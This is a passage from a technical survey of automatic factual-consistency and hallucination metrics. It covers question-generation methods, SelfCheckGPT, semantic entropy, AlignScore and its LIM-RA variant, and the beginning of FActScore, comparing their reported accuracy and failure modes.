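The threshold makes the consistency score strict. When similarity is measured by word-overlap F1, "a stimulating effect" and "stimulating effects" would score 0, although they mean the same thing. With the larger of the two language models, word overlap still agreed with human judgments better than comparing embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) did on five of seven datasets. This may be because two different names or dates can have similar embeddings.

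Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, which without ties is the share of pairs that the metric orders as people do, minus the share that it reverses. On SummEval, the tau for consistency was 0.683, compared with 0.567 for QuestEval. These values appear to come from ranking whole systems, not single summaries. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and 0.683 is 82/120, or 101 pairs ordered as people did minus 19 reversed.

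Agreement was much lower on the two datasets from the QAGS study. A single system wrote all the summaries in each dataset, so the metric had to rank individual summaries. The best tau was 0.311 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.203 on XSum. QuestEval reached 0.173 and 0.182, so the large language model clearly improved agreement only on CNN/DailyMail.

The results for long documents are less certain. For government reports, the consistency tau ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 depending on how the metric compared answers, and no value was statistically significant. For scientific papers it was as high as 0.485, but the ranking covered only 12 systems and was sensitive to small changes. In one setting, using 5 to 7 questions per summary instead of 3 to 5 raised the tau from 0.12 to 0.42.

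Three people also checked a sample of the questions and answers. They found that 92% of the questions were about key information, but only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should include. A summary can therefore get a perfect coverage score and still omit something important.

### Checking a model against its own answers

Some methods generate questions to test whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether evidence supports its claims. They compare a model's answer with other answers from the same model, assuming that these will agree if the model knows the fact and vary if it made the fact up.

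*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tries five ways of making this comparison, one of which uses questions. After a model writes a passage, SelfCheckGPT has it write 20 more from the same prompt. It then generates four-option multiple-choice questions from each sentence of the original. A separate QA model answers each question from the original passage and from each of the new ones. In the basic version, a question's inconsistency score is the share of new passages that lead to a different answer from the original, so the score is 0.7 if 14 of the 20 do. A sentence's score is the average over its questions. A refined version also takes into account how answerable each question is.

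The test set was 238 passages by GPT-3, nearly all about people, in which annotators had marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as wholly or partly inaccurate. The researchers measured how well each method found these sentences using the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random scores would get 73.0. The question-answering version reached 84.3. An entailment model, which checked whether the new passages contradicted the sentence, reached 92.5. Asking a language model whether each new passage supported the sentence gave 93.4. Simply scoring each sentence by how rarely its least common word occurred in the passages gave 85.6, slightly better than question answering.

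Manakul and colleagues also tried using the first paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article as evidence in place of the 20 new passages. For the prompted language model, the correlation with human scores for whole passages rose from 0.783 to 0.859. For the question-answering version, it fell from 0.611 to 0.573, perhaps because a single paragraph answers only some of the questions.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used questions for a different reason: to keep a model's new answers on the same fact as the original claim. If a model instead rewrites a sentence of a biography, it may write about the person's family one time and their profession the next, and that variation is little evidence of whether the original claim was right.

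Their method splits a biography into claims and generates six questions for each. The model that wrote the biography then gives three fresh answers to each question. An entailment model groups these answers and the original claim by meaning, and the method computes the entropy of the groups:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of the four answers in each group. *H* ranges from 0, when all four answers agree, to ln 4 (about 1.39), when all four differ. The claim's score is the average *H* over its six questions, and a high score suggests that the model made the claim up.

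Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 21 biographies written by GPT-4, containing 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. Semantic entropy had a higher ROC AUC for identifying the wrong claims than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also did better than showing GPT-4 the fresh answers and then asking about the original one, although that method did slightly better once the researchers discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims. The test is small, and the researchers said the main source of errors was generating well-targeted questions.

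The method cannot catch mistakes that a model makes consistently. If GPT-4 has learned a wrong date and repeats it every time, the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore present it as a way to find arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, rather than as a general test of truth. A true claim also gets high entropy if the model is unsure of it, even when Wikipedia plainly supports it.

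Later work has kept the idea but changed the steps. The prompts for *IUQ* (2026) ask for only one question per claim and for a judgment of how much of a given context contradicts the claim. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) compares facts extracted from several responses instead of generating questions.

Short fresh answers may also differ from what the same model writes in a long text. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) introduces a benchmark that checks whether a model is right or wrong about the same fact in both settings. Semantic entropy can understate the problem when the two disagree. Suppose a biography gives a wrong birthplace, but the model names the right one all three times when asked directly. Three of the four answers then fall in one group and the biography's answer in another. The entropy is only 0.56, out of a maximum of 1.39,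 although all three fresh answers contradict the claim.

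## Where generated questions go wrong

A question-based metric can give a text the right score while flagging the wrong words. It produces questions and answers along with its score, and these should help a reader find the error. Wang and colleagues wrote that the questions and answers behind QAGS "indicate which tokens of a summary are inconsistent and why". Other researchers then built systems that use such questions to correct summaries.

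In the coffee reply, for example, Q² gives the question "What is very acidic?" a score of 0 and assigns that score to "coffee", even though that phrase is correct. The error is in "very", which has no score of its own.

### Testing whether the metrics find the wrong words

*Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tested QuestEval and QAFactEval on summaries in which annotators had marked each wrong word. The summaries came from two datasets, CLIFF and GD21. In CLIFF, the language models BART and PEGASUS summarized CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. In GD21, BART alone summarized XSum articles. The test sets had 150 summaries from each part of CLIFF and 46 from GD21.

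Both metrics score each name or noun phrase by how well the article's answer matches it. Kamoi and colleagues turned these scores into verdicts of "correct" or "wrong" using thresholds they had tuned on separate summaries. They counted a phrase as wrong if the annotators had marked any word in it.

For comparison, they used two methods that don't generate questions. Exact match labels a phrase wrong if any noun, number, adjective or pronoun in it does not occur in the article. DAE is a trained classifier that checks each grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject. The table gives each method's F1 for finding the wrong phrases.

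| Method | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Exact match beat both question-based metrics on all three test sets, although its lead over QAFactEval on GD21 was not statistically significant. These figures overstate the metrics' performance because they cover only phrases that both metrics scored. QAFactEval's question filter removes about 30% of phrases, so the metric cannot find errors in them.

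On GD21, the question-based metrics were better than exact match and DAE at separating consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, but worse at identifying which phrases were wrong. Changing the threshold would not have solved this, because neither question-based metric reached high precision at any setting.

Some of the exact values are uncertain because errors were rare. Only 1.9% of the phrases in the CNN/DailyMail summaries were wrong, or about 44 phrases, and GD21 had even fewer. Exact match is also a poor metric. It probably did well on XSum because the summarizers often added details missing from the article, but it would miss errors in a summary that combined the article's own words wrongly.

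### Questions that copy the error

Kamoi and colleagues traced many of the failures to *inherited errors*, which are false details carried from the summary into a question. One summary describes someone who has been collecting matchbox labels "for the past 15 years", but the article supports only the matchbox labels. To check the phrase "matchbox labels", the metric generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't mention 15 years, so a good QA model returns no answer, and the metric marks "matchbox labels" as wrong.

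Generated questions often inherit errors from the summary. In the inconsistent XSum summaries from CLIFF, 48% of QuestEval's questions and 99% of QAFactEval's copied at least one wrong word. The shares were lower for CNN/DailyMail, at 26% and 45%, probably because those summaries have several sentences and a question usually draws on only one. QAFactEval's questions copy more errors because they are longer, averaging 21 words on CLIFF's XSum summaries compared with 14 for QuestEval's.

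The effect on correct phrases is clearest for QAFactEval on CNN/DailyMail. It accepted 93% of correct phrases when the question contained no inherited error, but only 65% when the question contained a detail absent from the article. On CLIFF's XSum summaries, the figures were 65% and 64%, so inherited errors explain little of why QAFactEval rejected correct phrases there. On GD21, it accepted only 29% of correct phrases even when the questions had no inherited errors.

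Inherited errors do much less harm to the score of a whole text, and can even make it more accurate. They occur only in texts that already contain an error, so they lower scores that should be low. Suppose a summary has five phrases, one of them wrong. If only the wrong phrase fails, the summary scores 0.8 and passes a threshold of 0.5. If the false detail also gets into the other four questions and makes them unanswerable, the summary scores 0 and fails, as it should. Q² detects the error in the coffee reply in the same way.

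This helps explain why Fabbri and colleagues got their best results for whole summaries with long questions that stayed close to the summary's wording. But these questions also make it harder to tell which part of the summary is wrong.

### Errors outside the noun phrases

About a quarter of the wrong words in the test sets were outside the names and noun phrases that QuestEval and QAFactEval examine. The share was 24.5% for CNN/DailyMail, 27.6% for CLIFF's XSum summaries and 28.9% for GD21. Roughly half of these words were prepositions and main verbs, such as "have caused", "forcing" and "to close for" in a GD21 summary about flooding at a Derbyshire theme park. Between 13% and 21% were punctuation marks, so these shares somewhat overstate how much meaning the metrics overlook.

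Kamoi and colleagues excluded all these words from their comparison, so the low F1 scores do not reflect them. A question about a noun phrase can still lower the summary's score by repeating a wrong verb, but the metric then marks the noun phrase as the error.

### Long questions, short questions and human questions

Shorter questions copy fewer errors from the summary, but they can have several right answers. In another of the paper's examples, a summary correctly names Cambridgeshire as a place with heavy rain. The summary names no other place, so "Where was there heavy rain?" has only one answer there. The article reports heavy rain in several places, so the QA model may reasonably answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", and the metric would then mark "Cambridgeshire" as wrong. Adding details from the summary would narrow the question, but any of those details might be false, and the metric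 cannot determine beforehand which are true.

To test whether better questions would solve the problem, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions themselves, covering 793 phrases in 150 CLIFF summaries. For each phrase they wrote the shortest question that a reader of the summary could answer unambiguously, the longest reasonable one and, where possible, some in between. In one summary, plans for a new hospital in Somerset had received a £3m boost from the government. For "a new hospital", the shortest question was "What does the plan propose to build?" The longest version added the £3m and its source.

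They then ran QAFactEval with these questions instead of its own. It located errors about as well with the short, intermediate or long questions as with the automatic ones, so clumsy or ungrammatical questions were not the main cause of the failures.

Only an "oracle" condition did significantly better. It used the highest-scoring human question for each correct phrase and the lowest-scoring one for each wrong phrase. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that most phrases have a question of suitable length, but that no clear pattern identifies it. A real metric cannot copy the oracle, because this selection requires knowing beforehand whether the phrase is wrong. The oracle's results also overstate what better selection could achieve, because picking the most favourable of several scores would improve the results even if the scores differed only by chance.

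Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment models instead of generated questions. They argue that a very long question and its answer together restate nearly the whole sentence, so checking the pair is already a weak form of entailment. Answering the question and comparing two answers only adds chances for error.

### Generated questions against "True or False?"

Min and colleagues made a more direct comparison while developing FActScore's automatic judge. They had a 7-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA language model check atomic facts in two ways. The facts came from biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based system PerplexityAI. In the first method, the model received the fact followed by "True or False?" In the second, it generated a question and an expected answer from the fact, answered the question separately and compared the two answers.

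| Information given to the model | Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved Wikipedia passages | Generated question | 65.3 | 58.2 | 47.3 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia passages | "True or False?" | 78.9 | 71.4 | 69.2 |
| Other biographies by the same system | Generated question | 65.3 | 63.2 | – |
| Other biographies by the same system | "True or False?" | 68.0 | 61.9 | – |
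| None | Generated question | 56.5 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| None | "True or False?" | 57.3 | 55.3 | 41.7 |
| None | Random guessing | 50.5 | 50.2 | 43.2 |

The figures are F1 scores, apparently averaged over supported and unsupported facts. With retrieved passages, the "True or False?" prompt scored 13 to 22 points higher than generated questions, which were only 4 points better than guessing on PerplexityAI's facts. Generated questions did slightly better in one case, when the model checked ChatGPT's facts against other ChatGPT biographies, although Min and colleagues wrote that the direct prompt was better with every method.

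The main problem was vague questions. For the supported fact that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the model generated the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and expected the answer "Architect", but then found the answer "Vice President". Both answers are correct, but they don't match, so the method marked the fact as unsupported. As with the Cambridgeshire problem, this can happen even when the text contains no error.

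Such mismatches make the method more likely to label a fact "not supported", which causes the most errors when most of the facts are supported. That fits the result for PerplexityAI, which had the widest gap between the two methods with retrieval. Human annotators had found nearly six supported facts in its biographies for every unsupported one.

Yes/no questions, like those in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, avoid the mismatch. "Is Samuel Oboh an architect?" has one right answer, whatever other jobs he holds. But asking this question is almost the same as asking whether the fact is true.

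### Judging the question and answer together

*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) keeps the questions but drops the step of answering them from the evidence. In one of its examples, a summary mentions "a man who died of measles". The article confirms that he had measles but reports that the cause of death was still unknown. Q² generates the question "Who died of measles?" and marks "a man" as wrong. It rejects four of the summary's five phrases, including the post-mortem examination, which did take place.

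QASemConsistency instead generates a short question for each relation between a verb or similar word and one other part of the sentence. It replaces most of the remaining details with "someone" or "something". The summary yields question-answer pairs such as "Who died? A man", which the article supports, and "How someone died? from measles", which it does not. A judge model decides whether the evidence supports each pair as a whole.

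Short questions are safer here than in Q² because the judge does not have to choose an answer. "Where was there heavy rain? Cambridgeshire" can pass even if it also rained in Norfolk. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy against human labels for individual pairs was 76% on CLIFF summaries, 82% on biographies and 79% on answers from search engines.

Cattan and colleagues also asked people which summary was more consistent in each of 37 pairs of CLIFF summaries. The correlation between these preferences and the difference in scores was 0.54 for their method with GPT-4o as the judge, and 0.20 for a conventional question-based metric. On 16 pairs of biographies, the correlation was 0.81 for the conventional metric and 0.71 for their method using human labels instead of a judge model. With so few pairs, that difference may be due to chance.

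The question form itself did no harm in this setting. When the researchers rewrote the pairs as plain statements, the balanced accuracy of another judge, Gemma 2 9B, fell by 3 to 6 points. But a much smaller model did the rewriting, and its mistakes may account for part of the drop.

### Whether stronger models change the result

Kamoi's and Min's experiments used models that are now several generations old, and the kinds of text they checked have changed too. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) ran QAFactEval on summaries of everyday conversations and counted every phrase whose question was unanswerable as an error. QAFactEval's F1 for locating errors was 10.2 on summaries by older models and 8.5 on summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B. Prompting ChatGPT to list the unsupported passages and then check each one gave an F1 between 24 and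 33, depending on the prompt and the summaries.

QAFactEval did badly on whole summaries as well, with balanced accuracies of 45% and 40%, which are worse than guessing. These results may be unreliable because the paper describes summaries scoring above a threshold as inconsistent, whereas a high QAFactEval score means the summary is consistent. If the calculation followed that description, it would explain the below-chance results.

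A better QA model alone would not remove inherited errors, since "no answer" is the right response to the question about 15 years of collecting. A modern language model could instead reply that the person collects matchbox labels but that the article does not mention 15 years, which would correctly identify the duration as the unsupported part. But *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that methods that handle questions with false assumptions better tend to be worse at answering ordinary ones. In a metric, this could cause more false alarms on accurate texts.

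Nguyen and colleagues offer indirect evidence that newer models can produce useful questions. They gave a language model the mismatched answers from their metric and asked it to correct the summary. Among summaries with low consistency scores, the average score rose by between 28% and 47%. They used the same metric to select these summaries and measure the improvement, so some of the rise may come from summaries that had scored too low by chance. Across all summaries, the change ranged from a 6% fall to a 7% rise.

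Locating errors is also difficult without generated questions. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe every inconsistency in a summary. The best F1 was 0.67. Letting the models reason freely gave an average F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for splitting the summary into atomic facts and checking each one.

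The models most often missed details that were true but absent from the source, such as the name of the asteroid that a Japanese spacecraft had visited. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o detected 88% of the replacements. It had apparently relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. A QA model that did the same could answer a question from memory and so hide an unsupported detail.

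More recent results suggest that training on labelled errors helps more than prompting a stronger model. In *HalluPeer* (2026), which covers errors in scientific peer reviews, GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.58 when a partial overlap with the erroneous passage counted, and 0.46 when it had to mark the exact words. Qwen3-32B, trained for the task, reached 0.86 on the exact words. In *ToolHACE* (2026), which covers answers based on the output of software tools, a trained Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.79 and beat much larger prompted models. Neither result comes from a metric that generates questions, so the comparison that Kamoi and colleagues made in 2022 still needs repeating with current models.

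## AlignScore: one trained model for all kinds of support

Kamoi and colleagues recommended entailment models over methods based on generated questions. AlignScore, which appeared the following year, is a broader entailment model. Its classifier estimates how well a passage supports a sentence. An ordinary entailment model is trained only on pairs of texts labelled for entailment, but AlignScore's developers also used data from six other tasks, including question answering, because each involves judging whether two texts carry the same information.

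### Seven tasks and three kinds of label

AlignScore uses a classifier, called an alignment function, built on RoBERTa, a language model that is very small by current standards. One version has 125 million parameters. The classifier was trained on 4.7 million examples from more than 30 datasets, with each example converted into a context, a claim and a label.

The datasets label their examples in different ways, so the classifier has three outputs. Zimin, Shamsutdinova and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian*, list which data train which output in their Russian version:

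- a three-way label (aligned, neutral or contradiction) for most of the entailment and fact-verification data;
- a two-way label (aligned or not aligned) for paraphrases, question answering and information retrieval;
- a number for text similarity.

Each output has its own small network on top of the shared language model, and all three are trained together. The AlignScore of a text is normally the probability of "aligned" from the three-way output.

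### How a question becomes a training pair

A question-answering dataset contains passages, questions and answers, but no claims. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi describe how AlignScore's developers converted them. Suppose the passage is the coffee evidence, the question is "What in coffee stimulates people?" and the answer is "caffeine". (This example is invented.)

1. A language model turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "Caffeine in coffee stimulates people." The passage becomes the context and the statement becomes the claim, with the label "aligned".
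2. Many datasets contain only correct answers, so the developers had to produce wrong ones. They masked the correct answer in the passage and had a T5 model answer the question from what was left. If T5 answers "sugar", the claim becomes "Sugar in coffee stimulates people", with the label "not aligned".

The second step can mislabel supported claims. T5 may well answer "caffeine" even when the word is hidden, and the claim is then labeled "not aligned". Wang, Kulkarni and Qi found that many of the generated answers were similar or identical to the correct ones.

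Training the classifier on question answering also doesn't guarantee that it learns the task. Zimin and colleagues tested their Russian version on RACE, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each. The classifier accepted 99.8% of the correct answers, but only 25% of the answers it accepted were correct, so it must have accepted nearly every answer. Its ROC AUC was 0.524, compared with 0.897 on one of the entailment datasets. The Russian model learned from about 119,000 examples, most of them machine-translated, so the English original may do better.

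### The formula and the coffee reply

AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, breaking only between sentences, and splits the generated text into single sentences. It compares every sentence with every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages these scores:

AlignScore = (1 / *m*) × Σ*ⱼ* max*ᵢ* *a*(*cᵢ*, *sⱼ*)

Here *m* is the number of sentences in the generated text, *sⱼ* is one of those sentences, *cᵢ* is a chunk of the source, and *a* is the probability of "aligned".

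The coffee evidence is a single sentence, so there is only one chunk. The scores below are illustrative.

| Sentence in the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| coffee is very acidic. | 0.20 |
| it has stimulating effects on humans. | 0.96 |

The average is (0.20 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.58. Unlike Q², AlignScore always includes the word "very" in what it checks. But it gives the reader less information, because the score of 0.20 applies to the whole first sentence and doesn't show what is wrong with it.

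The score also depends on punctuation. If the reply were "coffee is very acidic and has stimulating effects on humans", AlignScore would treat it as one sentence. A classifier that requires support for the whole sentence might then give the reply 0.20 instead of 0.58, although its content is the same.

Splitting the reply also separates "it" from "coffee". That does no harm here, because the evidence is only about coffee. But if a reply described tea and then added "it has stimulating effects on humans", the second sentence would get the same high score when checked against the coffee evidence.

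### What the best chunk can miss

Taking the best chunk's score works well when one passage contains all the support for a sentence, but the score can be too low when the support is spread out. Suppose a long article says near the beginning that coffee is slightly acidic and near the end, in a different chunk, that it stimulates people. If those chunks score 0.40 and 0.35 for the sentence "Coffee is slightly acidic and stimulates people", the sentence gets 0.40, even though the article as a whole supports it. Overlap between chunks helps only when the two pieces of support are close together.

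The maximum can also hide a contradiction. If an article gives a company's profit as $5 million and corrects it to $3 million several pages later, a summary that repeats the first figure can get a high score from the first chunk, and the low score from the later chunk has no effect.

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured the effect of chunking on another metric, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can normally read a long document in one piece. When they split the document into 500-token chunks and kept the best result, the metric labelled claims as supported 6% less often on average. It became stricter, recognizing fewer of the supported claims but catching more of the unsupported ones.

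They then looked at claims whose two-word sequences did not all match within a single chunk, which suggests that the support might be spread across several chunks. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of these claims. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. AlignScore's chunks are even shorter, so it probably has the same problem.

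HallDetect, the detector by Oukelmoun and colleagues, splits the document into 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts and also keeps it whole, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks. For each claim, it takes the highest entailment probability from any chunk and subtracts the highest contradiction probability from any chunk. This could catch both the spread-out support and the corrected profit. However, each extra chunk is another chance for the entailment model to detect a contradiction that isn't there.

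### A better model from a tenth of the data

Wang, Kulkarni and Qi examined AlignScore's training data and concluded that much of it was doing no good. Their own model, LIM-RA (short for "Less Is More – Robust AlignScore"), keeps AlignScore's way of splitting texts and averaging scores but changes the training. They made four main changes to the data:

- They removed four datasets that did not improve the results.
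- They dropped examples with contexts of 512 tokens or more, because the model might cut off the very sentence that supported the claim.
- They discarded generated "wrong" answers that were too similar to the right one.
- They stopped turning questions and answers into statements, because the statements were often poor, and simply joined the question and answer together. Having a newer language model write the statements did not help either.

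They then took 20,000 examples from each remaining dataset, for a total of 452,000, about a tenth of the original number. Training AlignScore had taken five days on eight GPUs.

They also replaced RoBERTa with DeBERTa, a similar model that someone else had already trained on entailment. The table shows how much each change contributed to the average ROC AUC over three benchmarks.

| Starting model | Further training | ROC AUC (%) |
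|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (AlignScore) | 4.7 million original examples | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa | 452,000 cleaned examples | 84.1 |
| DeBERTa | 452,000 cleaned examples | 83.6 |
| DeBERTa trained on entailment | None | 82.1 |
| DeBERTa trained on entailment | 452,000 cleaned examples | 86.0 |
| DeBERTa trained on entailment (LIM-RA) | Cleaned examples plus altered names and numbers | 86.4 |

With the same starting model, the smaller, cleaner dataset improved the result by only 0.9 points. Most of LIM-RA's lead came from combining the cleaned data with a model that had already been trained on entailment. That model came within 1.1 points of AlignScore without any of the seven-task data. An entailment-trained RoBERTa reached only 71.6, so the value of the extra tasks depends heavily on the starting model.

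The best amount of training data also depends on the model. Performance peaked at 452,000 examples for DeBERTa but at 1.6 million for RoBERTa. Both models therefore did better with part of the dataset than with all of it, but the best share is not always a tenth.

The comparison slightly disadvantages AlignScore. The researchers left out its usual clean-up rules, such as capitalizing the first letter of a text, to treat all the models alike, and AlignScore scored lower than its developers had reported.

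### A misspelled name and a missing comma

AlignScore can ignore a change that matters and react strongly to one that doesn't. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi give an example of each.

| Claim | AlignScore | LIM-RA |
|---|---|---|
| Archduchess Marie Louise was 18 when she married Napoleon | 0.991 | 0.954 |
| The same claim with "Mari Louze" | 0.965 | 0.438 |
| The Blue Ridge Mountains are typically 2,000 ft high | 0.981 | 0.943 |
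| The same claim with "2000 ft" | 0.021 | 0.862 |

The source supports the first and third claims. Removing the comma from "2,000" lowers AlignScore's estimated probability that the claim is supported from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

To correct such failures, the researchers created more training examples by altering claims that their contexts supported. They had the language model Mistral-7B change one or two letters in the names of people and organizations, and labelled the results as unsupported. Mistral-7B also rewrote numbers, both harmlessly, such as "one hundred" for "100", and incorrectly, such as "101".

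On test examples made in the same way, AlignScore's ROC AUC was 64.3% for names and 86.4% for numbers. The version of LIM-RA trained without the new examples scored about the same, at 64.0% and 88.0%, so cleaning the data had not solved the problem. With the new examples, LIM-RA reached 84.8% and 91.8%. AlignScore's result for numbers suggests that the missing comma is an unusually bad case.

It is debatable whether "Mari Louze" is a factual error. Most readers would see it as a misspelling of the right name, as they would "Abrahem Lincoln", an example from the prompt used to create the altered names. Being strict about spelling makes sense if a single letter may distinguish two people or companies, but it will cause false alarms on informal text.

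### Rewriting a summary without changing its facts

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their facts. The summaries covered European Court of Human Rights judgments, science fiction stories and computer science papers. The table gives AlignScore's averages.

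| Version of the summary | Legal judgments | Stories | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Made more concise | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Simplified sentences | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Synonyms | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Reworded with negations | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated source sentence added | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

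Paraphrasing the legal summaries lowered the average from 0.52 to 0.38. Errors in GPT-4o's paraphrases probably don't explain the drop, because an entailment model flagged only 0.4% of the paraphrased sentences as contradicting the original summary. But that check would miss added details that don't contradict the original, and nobody checked the paraphrases by hand.

The negated versions are harder to interpret because the same check found contradictions in 54% to 68% of their sentences. Mujahid and colleagues argue that many of these sentences look contradictory only out of context. But in one of their examples, the original describes a type of fluid simulator as learning from observations, and the rewrite states that it does not. A good metric should give such a rewrite a lower score. On the stories, two other metrics' scores fell, MiniCheck's from 0.56 to 0.30 and UniEval's from 0.68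 to 0.32, while AlignScore's rose slightly. AlignScore may therefore seem stable because it misses errors.

Adding a sentence from the source raised all three averages, as expected from the formula. If the coffee reply also contained a sentence copied from its evidence that scored 0.99, its average would rise from 0.58 to 0.72, even though the error would remain. Mujahid and colleagues took their rewriting method from *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024), which also tested whether phrases with no factual content could raise a score.

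The low averages for the original summaries are also suspicious, because people wrote those summaries. The averages partly reflect how the researchers supplied the evidence. They searched the source for the sentences most similar to each summary sentence and added a few neighbouring sentences, instead of using AlignScore's usual chunks. The table uses one neighbour on each side. Going from no neighbours to two on each side raised the legal average from 0.36 to 0.64 and the story average from 0.10 to 0.24. AlignScores from different set-ups are therefore not comparable, even for the same summaries.

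In the legal summaries and the stories, AlignScore also gave lower scores to general sentences that resembled many parts of the source. This is consistent with the problem of support being spread across the source. But the study had no human labels, so some of those sentences may have been less accurate.

### Serious and harmless changes in medical reports

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) created 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports for *ReEvalMed*, each with an original and an altered version. Half of the alterations were clinically serious, such as a mass of 8 cm instead of 3 cm. The others were harmless, such as a breathing tube within 0.9 cm of a landmark instead of within 1 cm. Clinicians reviewed all the pairs.

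AlignScore gave the seriously wrong reports an average of 71.5 out of 100 and the harmless variants 63.1, the reverse of what a clinician would want. For changes to sizes and distances, the averages were 77.6 and 25.8 respectively.

Li and colleagues blame a lack of medical knowledge, but the design of the test probably contributed. They kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with serious errors, but often cut the pairs with harmless changes down to the altered part. Because AlignScore averages its sentence scores, a false sentence lowers a long report's score only slightly, while a harmless change in a one-sentence report can remove nearly the whole score. Seven of the nine metrics in the study, including BLEU and ROUGE-L, gave higher average scores to the serious errors than to the harmless changes.

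Omissions also raised the average for serious errors. In the four categories that listed them separately, reports with serious omissions averaged about 93, because AlignScore does not check for missing information. Without the omissions in those four categories, both serious and harmless, serious errors still averaged about 66 and harmless changes about 58.

Support is also different from importance. "Within 1 cm" does not imply "within 0.9 cm", so a strict metric should lower the score, even though the difference wouldn't matter to any doctor.

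### A hundred summaries of the same article

Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, had three small language models summarize 32 news articles, 32 medical papers and 32 Indian court judgments 100 times each, with the same prompt. For one news article, the AlignScores of Gemma 3's summaries averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Their BERTScores, which compare the meanings of a summary's words with those of the words in a human-written summary, averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.02. For each model, the AlignScores of at least one news article's summaries spanned 99% or more of the scale.

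Bhatnagar and colleagues conclude that BERTScore is the more stable and trustworthy metric. Their experiment can't establish that, because the 100 summaries are different texts and some may contain errors that others don't. A metric that gave every summary 0.65 would be perfectly stable but couldn't detect errors. To find out whether scores vary because a metric is unstable or because the summaries differ in accuracy, people would have to label the errors in the summaries or rewrite the summaries without changing their facts.

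Length probably explains part of the variation. The news summaries were short, so a change in one sentence's score could change the average a lot. With Gemma 3, the widest range of scores for any document was 0.997 on news but 0.57 on medical papers, which had longer summaries. A single summary per document is a poor basis for comparing models by AlignScore, especially on short texts.

### Current uses

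Researchers still use AlignScore, partly because it is fast. In tests by Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, it took 0.18 seconds per text on a single GPU, about a third as long as GPT-3.5.

In *Divide-Prompt-Refine*, Lin, Menke and colleagues (2026) chose AlignScore as their main measure of factual consistency for machine-written abstracts of biomedical papers. They expected it to handle paraphrases better than metrics based purely on entailment. The drop on paraphrased legal summaries gives some reason to doubt this, although biomedical papers may be easier.

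Lin and colleagues' results also depend on the metric. On one dataset, their system scored slightly higher than the best older system on AlignScore (0.765 versus 0.755) but lower on MiniCheck (0.794 versus 0.872). They suggest that MiniCheck penalizes abstracts that don't reuse the source's wording. That is possible, but the scores alone can't show which metric is right.

AlignScore can also be used to check the results of training. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) trained summarizers to prefer whichever of two summaries scored higher on two other metrics, discarding pairs on which those metrics disagreed. For the BART model on XSum, the average AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6. Because AlignScore was not used to choose the training examples, this is better evidence of improvement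 than a rise in the two training metrics would be. The evidence is not fully independent, though, because one of those metrics also uses an entailment model to compare parts of the summary with parts of the source.

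## FActScore: counting supported atomic facts

FActScore works with smaller units than AlignScore's sentences. Min and colleagues found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A strict metric would reject all of those mixed sentences, and people may disagree about what "partly supported" means. The researchers therefore split the text into atomic facts and counted the facts that Wikipedia supported.

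### The formula and its assumptions

The score of a response *y* is the share of its atomic facts that the knowledge source supports:

*f*(*y*) = supported atomic facts in *y* / all atomic facts in *y*

A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts that it answers:

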